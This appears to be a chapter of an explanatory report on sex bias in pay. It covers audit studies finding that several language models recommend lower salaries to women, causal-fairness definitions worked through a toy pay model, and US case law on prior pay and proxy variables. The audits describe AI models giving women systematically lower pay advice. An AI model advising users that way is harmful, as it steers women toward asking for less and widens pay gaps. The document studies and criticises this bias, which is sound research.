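
### What language models advise when they know a person's sex

The toy model learns from one company's pay records. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the internet. A user can ask it to suggest a salary by sending a request, called a prompt. To test for bias, researchers send the same prompt many times and change only the clue to the person's sex.

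In an early test, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, 2024) asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 to recommend a salary for a job applicant. Some prompts gave only the applicant's name, and others added a biography. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recommendations differed by up to 5% between demographic groups.

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, stated the trait outright in prompts that began with a sentence such as "I am a female" and asked what starting salary to request for a junior or senior job in Denver, in one of five fields. They collected 30 answers to each version from four models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Of 400 comparisons between two groups, 111 showed a statistically significant difference, where chance alone would produce about 20. Only 40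 of the 400 compared men with women; the rest compared ethnic groups or types of migrant. In a deliberately extreme test, the models recommended significantly more for a male Asian expatriate than for a female Hispanic refugee in 35 of 40 cases.

The same stated identities barely changed how well the models answered knowledge questions. Only 5 of 720 comparisons were significant, and 2 remained so after correction for the number of tests. When the models graded a user's answers, the significant differences all favoured women, whose answers they accepted more often even when the answers were wrong. A model that passes a fairness test on one task may therefore still give unequal pay advice.

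Geiger and colleagues sent each of four versions of ChatGPT 98,800 prompts about the opening offer for a new graduate hire at Google. They varied the graduate's pronouns, university and degree subject, and whether the employee or the employer was asking. Pronouns made a significant difference in all four versions, but a smaller one than university or subject. The largest differences came from changing the version of ChatGPT or the side of the negotiation. Someone comparing the advice two people received could easily mistake a difference between versions for bias.

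Two studies from autumn 2026 used much newer models. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models for salaries, raises, counter-offers and freelance prices in India's technology industry. Each prompt stated one trait, such as caste, religion or gender, and answers to two otherwise identical prompts differed by 20.2% on average. For gender in English prompts, the average difference was 11.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, 17.1% for GPT-5.4 and 41.1% for Sarvam 105B, an Indian model.

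These averages don't show which group came out ahead, so a model whose answers varied at random would score badly without favouring any group. Nair and colleagues therefore also measured how consistently each model ranked the five gender identities, on a scale from 0 to 1. In English, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.22 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.06, which is indistinguishable from chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave women below-average figures and men above-average ones, while Kimi K2.5 gave men below-average figures.

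Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, found a consistent gap in favour of men in the United States. In their first study, 6,000 prompts asked for help negotiating a management or consulting job, and the user stated their sex and age. The amounts recommended to men were $2,408 higher on average, and higher in all six combinations of job and age. The advice on other terms also differed, with women receiving 80% of the suggestions to ask for childcare support and men receiving 61% of the suggestions to ask for shares in the company.

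The Equal Pay Act does not regulate the advice a chatbot gives a worker. But if women ask for less because of that advice and their employer pays people what they ask for, the advice leads to a pay gap.

### Names and wording

In their second study, Born and colleagues replaced the statement of sex with a first name and matching pronouns and sent 20,000 prompts to each of four models. All four recommended more for men. The difference was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. The researchers acknowledge that the average difference of $5,820 depends heavily on which models they chose. They used only names common among white Americans, and names can also suggest age or class.

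A model that favours women in hiring may still recommend paying them less, and the advantage in hiring would be no defence to an equal pay claim by a woman who got the job. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave identical résumés to models from 2023 and 2024. Women were 14.46% more likely than men to be recommended for hire, and most models also rated them as better qualified. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women. The gap was under 3 cents on the dollar overall and 11 cents in the worst case, Mistral's advice on consulting jobs. Telling the models to be fair or to explain their reasons did not reliably reduce bias.

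Résumés also reveal sex through the way people describe themselves. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymous résumés and added either a male or a female name, title and pronouns, along with stereotyped wording such as "decisive" and "technical lead" for men and "empathetic" and "people manager" for women. They asked five older models to estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The male version got a higher estimate from every model in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

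To separate the effects of names and wording, Keita and colleagues mixed the two on 300 résumés and tested four of the models. With the wording held fixed, a male name, title and pronouns raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models and had no detectable effect in GPT-4o-mini. For the senior expert, the effect was significant only in Llama. Male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations, by 1.0% to 2.9%, whichever name was on the résumé.

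In the toy model, prior pay lost all its weight once the data included sex. These résumés stated sex plainly with titles and pronouns, yet the wording still changed the salary, so it was more than a proxy for sex. This is closer to the case of the unrecorded skill, since "technical lead" may suggest a better-paid job. An employer could call that a legitimate difference, but if women and men describe the same work in different words, the model will set different salaries for them. The test probably overstates how often this happens, because the researchers gave every résumé stereotyped wording and did not check the phrases with human readers.

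The clue can be fainter still. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, put real conversations between people and chatbots before the same salary question and compared the answers by the sex each person had reported. Some users may have mentioned their sex in the conversation. Llama 3 recommended slightly higher salaries for women than for men, and the largest salary difference for any group was just over $400. Born and colleagues found a gap of $1,594 in men's favour in a later Llama model of the same size, so the direction of the gap may depend on the version or on how the clue reaches the model.

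A career gap could also act as a proxy, because women more often leave work to raise children. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether candidates with career gaps perform as well as others, and all ten leaned towards yes. A model that gives this answer may still recommend a lower salary for a candidate with a gap. None of the salary experiments varied whether a candidate had a career gap.

### When the prompt contains prior pay

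No published experiment appears to have measured how closely a language model's recommendation follows prior pay, as Agan and colleagues did for professional recruiters. Such an experiment would need to put prior pay in the prompt and vary it separately from sex.

The closest evidence is about other pay figures. *The Minimum Wage as an Anchor* (2022) tested GPT-3 for anchoring, the tendency of a judgment to drift towards a number just mentioned. GPT-3's answers about fair pay for a job moved towards the minimum wage given in the prompt, as human answers did, although the size of the effect differed. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) examined how a model scored freelancers for projects. The model gave little weight to their gender, but it scored them lower if their daily rate was above or below the recruiter's target, and its explanations described a low rate as a possible sign of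 limited experience.

The freelancer study suggests how prior pay might matter, although a freelancer's asking rate is not prior pay. If a model treats a low salary as evidence of low ability, a woman whose last employer underpaid her may look less qualified as well as cheaper to hire. The professional recruiters at least partly discounted the premium for men, but nobody has shown that a language model would do the same.

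Nair and colleagues included a salary in their counter-offer prompts, but it was the new employer's offer, set at 70%, 100% or 130% of the market rate, and not prior pay. Their comparisons also held the offer constant while changing the person's identity. An audit of that kind cannot detect the mechanism in the toy model. If both versions of a prompt state the same prior pay, changing the name from a man's to a woman's tests only the effect of the name, not the effect of a woman's salary being lower because an earlier employer underpaid her.

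## What does a causal analysis say about prior pay, and what are the objections to it?

In the toy pay model, part of each person's prior pay comes from skill and part from how earlier employers treated their sex, but the records contain only the total. To reason about the parts, a causal analyst writes down which quantities influence which, then calculates how an outcome would change if one of those influences were different. Since about 2017, computer scientists have used this approach to define discrimination by a model. Under their definitions, whether the toy model discriminates depends on how one classifies prior pay, and the appeals courts disagree about much the same question.

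### Four quantities and the arrows between them

A causal diagram has a node for each quantity and an arrow wherever one quantity directly influences another. The toy model needs four nodes, with these arrows:

- sex → prior pay
- skill → prior pay
- skill → recommended pay
- prior pay → recommended pay

Each node that receives an arrow has an equation. These are the toy model's, in thousands of dollars, with S for skill, W for being a woman (1 or 0) and N for the random amount:

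Prior pay: P = 50 + 10S − 5W + N

Recommended pay: R = 39 + 6S + 0.4P

The company can confirm the equation for recommended pay, because it is the model's own formula, but the equation for prior pay is a claim about earlier employers. No arrow runs from sex to skill, because women and men in this example have the skill equally often. No arrow runs directly from sex to recommended pay, because the model has no record of sex. Sex can therefore affect the recommendation only through prior pay.

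An intervention sets one quantity to a chosen value and leaves the equations for all the others unchanged. Researchers write do(P = 45) for setting everyone's prior pay to $45,000, which is different from selecting the people who happened to earn $45,000. Most of the lower-skilled people who earned that amount are women, but if everyone were assigned it, we could infer nothing about anyone's sex from it.

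Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, use an invented school system to show why the difference matters. The system fires 5.8% of teachers whose classes start the year with low scores and 5.8% of those whose classes start with high scores, so it seems to treat them alike. But most low-scoring classes are in poor neighbourhoods, where it fires hardly anyone. In rich neighbourhoods it fires 25% of teachers with low-scoring classes and under 7% of the rest. Recalculating the overall rates as though neighbourhood had no influence on which class a teacher gets gives 13% for teachers with low-scoring classes and 4.4% for the rest.

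### Resolving variables and proxies

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men and about 35% of the women who applied to its graduate school. The gap disappeared within departments, because women tended to apply to departments with fewer places per applicant. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causal diagrams, drew department choice as a step between sex and admission, and looked for discrimination in any effect of sex on admission that did not pass through that step.

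In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues turned this into a general definition. A resolving variable is one that the protected trait influences in a way "that we accept as non-discriminatory", as Pearl accepted department choice. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows leads to it from the protected trait without passing through a resolving variable. They call this the sceptic's viewpoint because it treats every path as suspect until someone justifies it.

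They also define the opposite default, in which every path is acceptable unless it passes through a variable that someone has labelled a proxy. Their proxy is narrower than a quantity that merely carries information about sex. It is a variable that sex affects, that correlates with sex and that in the analyst's view should not affect the prediction. A model shows no proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to one value or another leaves the spread of predictions unchanged:

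Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)) for every p and p′

Whether the toy model passes depends on how the company labels prior pay, even though the diagram and figures stay the same. If the company treats prior pay as a resolving variable, the model passes because the only path from sex to recommended pay runs through prior pay, so the whole $2,000 gap between equally skilled men and women counts as legitimate. If the company treats prior pay as a proxy, the model fails because raising everyone's prior pay by $10,000 raises every recommendation by $4,000. To satisfy the equation, the weight on prior pay must be zero, which leaves the formula 58 + 10S.

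Dropping a proxy from the inputs is not always enough. Suppose interviewers see applicants' salaries and give better-paid people higher ratings. In general letters, where X is the rating, the Greek letters are fixed numbers and the N terms are chance:

P = αW + N₁

X = γW + βP + N₂

R = λP + μX

If an analyst sets prior pay to p and substitutes, the recommendation becomes (λ + μβ)p + μ(γW + N₂). This is independent of p only if λ = −μβ, so the formula has to be μ(X − βP). For example, if each extra $10,000 of prior pay adds a point to the interviewers' rating, and each point adds $2,000 to the recommendation, the formula must subtract $200 for every $1,000 of prior pay to cancel that effect. If a company only deleted the salary column, prior pay would still affect the recommendation through the rating.

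To make the correction, the company needs β, the effect of prior pay on ratings, which it cannot get by comparing the ratings of people with different salaries. If interviewers also mark women down for reasons other than prior pay, that bias will explain part of the link between low pay and low ratings. The interviewers' own bias also still affects the recommendation through the term μγW, which remains after the correction because the definition blocks only paths that run through the variable someone has named.

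Pay records cannot show which diagram is right. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no test based only on the distribution of the data can generally determine whether a prediction shows unresolved discrimination, even once the resolving variables have been chosen. They built two cases with identical data. In one, sex influences a resolving variable and the best prediction uses that variable alone. In the other, the best prediction combines sex with a different variable. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such coincidences arise naturally when people design predictors, although researchers often assume they do not happen.

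The toy model has a simpler version of the same problem. The shortfall in women's prior pay could come from discrimination or from a difference in some unrecorded skill. If its average and spread were the same in both cases, the records would be identical.

### Changing one person's sex in the equations

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed a stricter definition in 2017, which they called counterfactual fairness. A model satisfies it if each person would receive the same prediction had they belonged to the other group, with their background factors unchanged. For a woman with skill s and prior pay p, the condition is:

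Pr(R with W set to 1 | S = s, P = p, W = 1) = Pr(R with W set to 0 | S = s, P = p, W = 1)

A lower-skilled woman who earned $47,000 has a random amount of $2,000, because the average for her group is $45,000. If W is set to 0 in the equations and her skill and random amount stay the same, her prior pay becomes $52,000 and her recommendation rises from $57,800 to $59,800. The increase is $2,000 for every woman, so the model is not counterfactually fair. It would be if it used only quantities that sex does not influence, such as skill and the random amount. But the company can recover the random amount from a salary only if it knows the person's sex.

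Counterfactual fairness rules out every influence of sex, including ones that most people accept. If women had fewer years of experience on average because more of them had cared for children, a model that based pay on experience would fail the test. Path-specific definitions allow an analyst to accept some causal paths from sex to the outcome and reject others. Nabi and Shpitser (2018) estimate the effect along the rejected paths and limit that effect when training the model. Chiappa (2019) corrects the variables that sex has influenced, removing only the influence that came through rejected paths.

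Suppose $3,000 of the $5,000 shortfall in women's prior pay arose because earlier employers paid them less than men in the same job, and $2,000 because more women than men worked for small nonprofits. With a weight of 0.4 on prior pay, these account for $1,200 and $800 of the gap in recommendations. Someone who objects only to unequal pay for the same job would remove the $1,200. Someone who thinks employers also steered women towards the nonprofits would remove both amounts, a total of $2,000. The company could not make either correction if its records contained only total prior pay.

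Plečko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis* connects these ideas to disparate impact law. It divides the difference between two groups into a direct effect, indirect effects through variables that the trait influences, and spurious effects from shared causes. An analyst lists the variables that business necessity covers, and the method requires the effects through all the others to be zero. In the toy model, the whole $2,000 is an indirect effect through prior pay, so it is permissible if prior pay is on the list and a violation if it is not. The two sides in a disparate impact case argue over what belongs on that list, and the method cannot settle the argument because it takes the list as given.

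### The appeals courts' rules as choices about a path

One can read the courts' three rules on prior pay as three ways of treating the path from sex through prior pay to the new salary. No court has adopted this interpretation, but it helps to quantify what each rule would excuse.

The toy model recommends an average of $69,000 for a higher-skilled man and $57,000 for a lower-skilled woman. We assume that a court finds their work equal. Of the $12,000 gap, $6,000 comes directly from the weight on skill and $6,000 from the man's prior pay, which was $15,000 higher than the woman's. Skill accounts for $10,000 of the difference in prior pay and sex for $5,000, so through prior pay, skill adds $4,000 to the gap and sex adds $2,000.

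| Rule | Treatment of the path through prior pay | Amount excused |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit | Never justifies a difference | $6,000 |
| Seventh Circuit | Acceptable unless there is evidence that discrimination shaped the earlier salary | $12,000 |
| Federal Circuit, read strictly | Acceptable as far as a legitimate factor accounts for it | $10,000 |

The Ninth Circuit's rule is like labelling prior pay a proxy. The company loses credit for $4,000 that is really due to skill, which seems harsh, but it can avoid this by paying for skill openly, as Christen advised in *Rizo*. The formula without prior pay, 58 + 10S, produces a gap of $10,000, all of it due to skill.

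Under the Seventh Circuit's rule, prior pay is a resolving variable by default. The middle position is closest to a path-specific definition, since it is most defensible when the employer's other factor explains why the man earned more before. The Eleventh Circuit applied it more loosely in *Irby*, excusing a gap because a second factor existed, even though experience probably did not fully explain the gap. Applied that way here, the middle position would excuse all $12,000.

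The comparison with the law is limited because causal definitions have no equivalent of a burden of proof. A causal diagram either includes an arrow from sex to prior pay or it doesn't, but in court often nobody knows whether sex affected prior pay, and the result depends on which side has to prove it.

This diagram also cannot represent the view of the *Boyer* dissenters, who would decide the matter by the employer's reason. An employer that matches salaries to fill posts quickly and one that does so because it expects women to accept lower pay could use the same formula, and their diagrams and numbers would then be identical.

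### Why removing only the effect of sex requires knowing it

In the basic toy model, the company can drop prior pay without losing anything it ought to pay for. That changes when prior pay also reflects a talent nobody recorded, worth $4,000 in this job. If the company itself has always paid fairly, it can train three formulas on its records:

| Formula | Extra pay for the talent | Women's pay compared with equally skilled men's |
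|---|---|---|
| Uses prior pay but not sex | $1,330 | $1,330 less |
| Uses neither | None | Equal |
| Uses both | $2,000 | Equal |

Kilbertus and colleagues derived the general form of this dilemma. In the toy model, suppose the recommendation is λS + μP and skill is accepted as a resolving variable. With skill held fixed, the recommendation still contains −5μW, the part of the earlier shortfall that the model passes on. If the formula cannot use sex, the only sure way to remove that term is to set μ to zero, which also discards everything legitimate in prior pay. If it can use sex, adding 5μW cancels the term exactly. With μ at 0.4, the correction is $2,000 for each woman, the same amount that training on fair pay produces by itself.

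Fitting the formula with sex in the data and then setting W to 0 for everyone works in the basic model, but here it leaves a larger pay gap than deleting sex before training. It removes the $2,000 correction and keeps the weight of 0.4, so women get $2,000 less than equally skilled men. If the developers had deleted sex before training, women would have got only $1,330 less.

The formula that treats both groups accurately is the hardest to defend in court. It recommends $61,000 for a lower-skilled man who earned $50,000 and $63,000 for a lower-skilled woman who earned the same. The Equal Pay Act protects men too, so the man would have a prima facie case. The company could answer that a woman who earned $50,000 has, on average, as much talent as a man who earned more, but that is a generalisation about women and may be false of this particular woman. In *Manhart*, the Supreme Court rejected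 higher pension contributions for women even though they rested on a true generalisation about lifespans, and the company's argument would probably fail for the same reason. The company's safest course is to find a way to measure talent directly.

### The objection that sex is not a separable cause

All of these definitions treat sex as separate from its consequences. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) rejects that separation for race. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) extends the argument to sex and to the causal diagrams computer scientists draw.

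They challenge an assumption called modularity. To calculate the effect of cutting one arrow, an analyst has to assume that each arrow is a separate mechanism, so that cutting it does not change the other arrows or what any node means. This holds for a thrown rock and the window it breaks, because the two exist independently and the throw comes before the break. But it does not hold for a water molecule and its hydrogen atoms, because the atoms make up the molecule rather than cause it, and removing one leaves something that is no longer water. Philosophers call this a constitutive relation.

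Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social categories are more like the molecule. Their main example is religion. A diagram might show "Catholic" as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and of believing the Pope infallible. Under modularity, an analyst could switch every Catholic to Saturday services at a temple without changing what "Catholic" means. That is absurd, because those practices are part of what Catholicism is. Likewise, in the Berkeley case, it is part of what being a man or a woman means in that society that more men than women apply to study mathematics. They grant that it is easy to imagine a particular Catholic who skips Mass, or a particular woman who studies mathematics. They object that the category itself would change if the overall pattern did.

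They support this with an argument about why discrimination matters. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being irrational and unkind, but earlobes have no social significance, and nobody would think of writing a law about them. If people with attached earlobes were regularly steered away from mathematics and towards the humanities, rejecting them would be a different sort of wrong. On this view, the patterns that causal diagrams list as effects of sex are what make sex discrimination worth prohibiting, so an analysis that sets them aside to isolate "sex on its own" leaves out what it is meant to study.

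Applied to prior pay, the argument weakens a distinction that much of the litigation depends on, between acting on sex and acting on one of its effects. If low pay for the same work is part of what it has meant to be a woman in the labour market, an employer that relies on an old salary may already be acting on sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann similarly doubt that the usual grounds can separate direct from indirect effects, or intentional discrimination from disparate impact. They do not conclude that every such act is wrong. Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination "a thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges an act. In her view, calculating what would have happened to someone of a different race cannot detect discrimination without an account of what the category consists of and a moral theory of fair treatment.

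This objection has less force against the toy model's $5,000 shortfall than against its node for skill. The shortfall is the difference between what earlier employers paid women and what they paid equally skilled men, which someone could check against payroll records. One company can remove it from its formula without anyone having to imagine a society in which sex means something else. The diagram has no arrow from sex to skill, because women and men have the skill equally often, and the $10,000 that the skill earns is treated as neutral. But employers may have paid less for some skills because women usually supplied them, as the speech therapists in *Enderby* suspected when they compared themselves with pharmacists. If we take the market price of each skill as given, the diagram will not show that discrimination.

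Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, extended the argument to experiments that change only what a decision-maker believes about someone's race. They say that perceiving a person's race often involves perceiving other things, such as likely income. If so, a researcher who holds those things constant has removed part of the treatment. They want researchers to state and defend their usually unstated assumptions about what race is and what fair treatment requires. They do not claim that testing for discrimination is impossible.

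In the recruiter experiment by Agan and colleagues, a blank salary box meant something different on a man's form than on a woman's. The researchers could measure that difference because they had randomised who left the box blank.

### Changing the signal instead of the person

Weinberger, a philosopher of science, thinks the critics have drawn too strong a conclusion. In a 2004 experiment, researchers sent employers similar résumés with names that people associate with either Black or white Americans, and the white-sounding names brought more callbacks. Weinberger (2023) points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that the researchers changed a signal of race, not anyone's race. They gave the signal the value it would normally have if the applicant were of the other race.

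He compares this with testing whether buyers pay more for a painting because it is authentic. A dealer can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer, even though no one can turn a forgery into an original. People value authenticity by social convention, but authenticity is not the same thing as the label. He argues that race can likewise be a social construct without being identical to the signals by which people recognise it, and that an experimenter can vary those signals without a theory of what race ultimately is.

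Weinberger acknowledges that this approach stops working when there are too many signals to adjust. In 2017 academics staged a debate between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton with the sexes reversed, and the actors copied the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had the original and wondered why he smiled so much. Perhaps the male actor should have smiled less, but then he should have changed other gestures too, and the list has no obvious end. With so many signals, it becomes hard to distinguish how Clinton would have fared as a man from how society treats male and female politicians.

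His proposal suits the experiments with names on résumés better than prior pay. He deliberately excludes indirect proxies such as redlining, in which lenders treat neighbourhoods differently according to who lives there. A pay model that uses prior pay is closer to redlining, since nothing in it identifies anyone as a woman. One could treat prior pay as the signal and raise a woman's prior pay by $5,000, to what it would have been had she been a man. Her recommended pay would then rise by $2,000, as in the counterfactual calculation, but the result would depend on the same disputed $5,000. Prior pay also reflects skill, so it is not an isolated signal like a name.

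Weinberger's case for keeping causal tests is partly practical. An employer may lawfully reject someone simply out of dislike, so a law against racial discrimination has to distinguish people who lost a job because of their race from people the employer just disliked. If changing someone's race meant changing everything about them, the law could not make that distinction. This argument is persuasive for disparate treatment claims, where the worker has to prove why the employer acted, but less so for the Equal Pay Act, under which a woman can win without proving any cause.

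### Effects that do not hold everything else equal

In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) questions an assumption shared by the critics and many of the researchers they criticise, that a causal effect must compare two people who are alike in every other respect. One French study sent employers applications from Muslims and Christians who were all of Senegalese origin, so that only religion differed. Public debate in France, however, is mostly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin. Leavitt argues that comparing those groups, with their different languages and backgrounds, also gives a well-defined causal effect, and that a suitable experiment can estimate it as rigorously as the narrower one.

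In the toy model, a man and a woman with the same skill and the same prior pay get the same recommended salary, so the effect of sex is zero. If prior pay is allowed to differ as it does between equally skilled men and women, the effect is $2,000. Both figures are correct. The company would prefer to report zero and the woman would prefer $2,000, and no further statistical analysis would show which one to use.

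To show that the choice can change a finding, Leavitt reanalysed an experiment in which Hispanic voters evaluated political candidates. The voters showed no detectable preference for a Hispanic candidate when he held the candidates' other traits equal, but they preferred the Hispanic candidate when he let those traits differ as they do between the groups.

The method depends on deciding who belongs to a category without looking at the traits associated with it. Leavitt bases membership in a racial category on descent, actual or presumed, so a white person arrested in a mostly Black neighbourhood is unusual but still white. This is easy for pay, since employers' records list people as men or women whatever they earned. The toy model can therefore coherently include a man whose prior pay was typical of women, though he would be unusual.

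This answers the claim that causal methods cannot represent a category together with its social content, but not the demand that researchers justify the comparison they choose. Leavitt agrees that the choice is substantive, not statistical, and cites a 2026 article by Hu among those arguing that studying the effects of race requires making moral judgments.

### Who checks the diagram and who chooses the paths

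Even if sex is accepted as a cause, a causal analysis is only as reliable as its causal diagram. Pearl's textbook *Causality* uses a test from a 1996 Seventh Circuit ruling as its model of discrimination. The test is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, reports the objection that this wording reduces race to something like skin colour. The post adds that path-specific methods avoid the problem only by assuming that the causal graph is already available.

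In the toy model, a wrong diagram can lead the company to pay women too much or too little. Suppose it adds $2,000 to women's recommended pay, assuming that discrimination explains the whole $5,000 shortfall in their prior pay. If discrimination explains only $3,000 and a difference in unrecorded skill explains the rest, the right correction is $1,200, and the company pays women $800 more than equally skilled men. If women had more of the unrecorded skill and discrimination cost them $7,000, the company still pays them $800 less than equally skilled men.

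Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, developed tools for this kind of check and tried them on data about law students and on a survey of British health service staff. The tools estimate how unfair a model becomes as an unmeasured common influence on two variables grows stronger. They can show that a conclusion survives modest errors, but not how large the errors are. For prior pay, measuring the errors would take the earlier employers' records.

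Deciding which variables are resolving is a moral judgment, so better records would not settle it. Kilbertus and colleagues define a resolving variable as one that the protected attribute influences in a way we "accept" as nondiscriminatory. Weinberger calls it a normative assumption that an employer who considers qualifications is not thereby discriminating, even though earlier discrimination may have limited who could acquire them. Two people who agree on every Berkeley admission figure can disagree about whether department choice is resolving, because one believes that women chose their departments freely and the other believes that schools discouraged them from mathematics.

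A causal diagram still shows which paths have been judged acceptable, unlike a formula trained on past salaries. Legislatures have already made some of these judgments in equal pay law. Congress accepted the path through seniority, and California rejected the path through prior pay. The federal Act does not mention prior pay, so it left the courts to decide whether that path is acceptable.

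## How can an input be tested for being a proxy?

A legislature can ban employers from using prior pay, but a pay model may have hundreds of inputs that no statute mentions, and someone has to work out which of them stand in for sex. American judges faced a version of this problem long before companies trained pay models, when they had to decide which facts about employees a statistician should hold constant in comparing men's and women's pay.

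### Tainted variables in pay cases

Suppose a university pays every assistant professor $60,000 and every full professor $80,000. It has promoted 60% of its men and 40% of its women, although their records are equally good. Men then earn $72,000 on average and women $68,000. If a statistician compares only men and women of the same rank, the gap disappears. In a case like this, lawyers call rank a tainted variable, meaning a control that itself reflects discrimination.

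The Second Circuit's decision in *Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz* (1989) depended on such a control. Women on the faculty sued under Title VII, alleging discrimination in rank, promotion and pay from 1973 to 1984. Their statistician, Mary Gray, predicted salaries from experience, doctorates and publications, and found that women earned between $1,036 and $2,277 a year less than predicted. She conceded that academic rank might affect pay, but left it out because she thought the university discriminated in awarding it.

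After a nine-month trial, the judge found that the women had not proved discrimination in rank. Their studies of rank and promotion left out other relevant factors and did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. The judge therefore accepted rank as a legitimate control and found Gray's main study flawed. The appeals court agreed, holding that the use of rank as a control depends on whether discrimination has tainted it at the particular institution. An earlier decision had allowed rank as a control if it was "clearly not tainted", which suggests that the employer must prove that rank is untainted. But the women lost because their evidence of taint was weak. The same judge ruled for one professor, Harriet Klapper, under the Equal Pay Act, which requires the employer to justify the pay gap.

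Leaving out too many controls is also a mistake. In the D.C. Circuit's *Coward v. ADT Security Systems*, a 1998 race discrimination case, a regression that controlled only for seniority showed Black employees earning about 12% less than white employees. The court excluded the regression because it ignored the type of work people did, when the plaintiffs' claim was that others earned more for similar work. But the court also cited its 1982 ruling that job grade is an inappropriate control when workers allege discriminatory promotion, since grade may itself reflect discrimination. Judge Sentelle, concurring, thought there was no single correct list of controls and that experts could argue over the merits of several.

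Prior pay raises the same difficulty, since the gap in the toy pay model is either $2,000 or zero depending on whether a statistician holds prior pay constant. The New Paltz judge could at least hear evidence about how the university awarded rank, but another employer usually set the prior pay.

### Measures of association

Courts examine one disputed control at a time, usually over months, so a company with hundreds of inputs needs a faster test. Lenders have the most practice with such tests, because US fair lending law has applied to them for about fifty years. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders check their models. Lenders typically begin by asking whether each input has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness, then measure how closely it correlates with a protected trait.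 Many sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists, and keep the red ones out of their models.

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. In the toy pay model, the correlation between being a woman and prior pay is −0.41 across all employees but −0.71 among people of equal skill. A company that investigated only inputs with a correlation stronger than 0.5 in either direction would flag prior pay only if it compared equally skilled people.

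Mutual information also picks up relationships that are not straight lines. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are unrelated. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, calculated it for a standard research dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The input most informative about sex was a person's relationship to the head of the household, with a score of 0.271, or about 43% of the total uncertainty about sex in that data. This score is an average across values that differ widely in how much they reveal. Of the 19,716 people listed as "husband", all but one were men, and of the 2,331 listed as "wife", all but three were women, while other values, such as "own child", reveal much less.

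Checking inputs one at a time also misses complex proxies, such as the 25 yes-or-no facts in the toy example, each of which has only a 0.2 correlation with sex. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that began admitting girls. Neither attendance nor age alone predicts sex well, but everyone who attended the school and is above a certain age is a man.

One way to test the inputs together is to train a second model to predict sex from all of them and see how well it does. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the one under test, because a linear formula would miss combinations, such as team and grade, that a more complex pay model could use. If testers search many combinations and subgroups, some will appear to reveal sex by chance.

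All these methods measure proxy capacity, meaning how well someone could recover the protected trait from a quantity. They do not show that a model uses that capacity. A photograph usually reveals a person's skin colour, but a system that checks whether the person is wearing a hard hat may not use that information.

### The Federal Reserve's definition

In 2007 the US Federal Reserve studied whether credit scores discriminate. It matched a national sample of credit records with Social Security data on people's race and other traits, which lenders usually may not collect. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) reports that the study concluded that scores affected groups differently, but that the characteristics behind them were not proxies for race or ethnicity. That conclusion depended on the Reserve's definition of a proxy, which *Now You See Me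 Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) summarises as an input that predicts the outcome only through its link to the protected trait.

To apply the definition to a pay model, a company can add sex to the data, retrain the model and see what happens to the input's weight. If the weight falls to zero, the input is a proxy. The toy pay model gives three different results for prior pay, depending on what the company rewarded in the past:

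| What the company paid for in the past | Weight on prior pay without sex | Weight with sex | Proxy under the definition? | Women's shortfall in recommended pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recorded skill, less $4,000 for women | 0.40 | 0 | Yes | $2,000 |
| The recorded skill and an unrecorded one, less $4,000 for women | 0.53 | 0.40 | No | $2,700 |
| Both skills, with nothing deducted for women | 0.27 | 0.40 | No | $1,300 |

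Under this definition, prior pay is not a proxy in the case where women lose most. This is because of the word "only", which excludes any input that has some predictive power of its own. Real salaries almost always reflect some skill that the new employer has not recorded, so the test would hardly ever identify prior pay as a proxy.

Sharma objects that the definition makes an input's status depend on the outcome the model predicts. That outcome is suspect for pay, because a pay model usually predicts salaries that the employer set. A lender, by contrast, predicts whether borrowers repay, which the lender does not decide. In the first row, prior pay is predictive only because this employer deducted $4,000 from women's salaries.

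### Looking for the most revealing values

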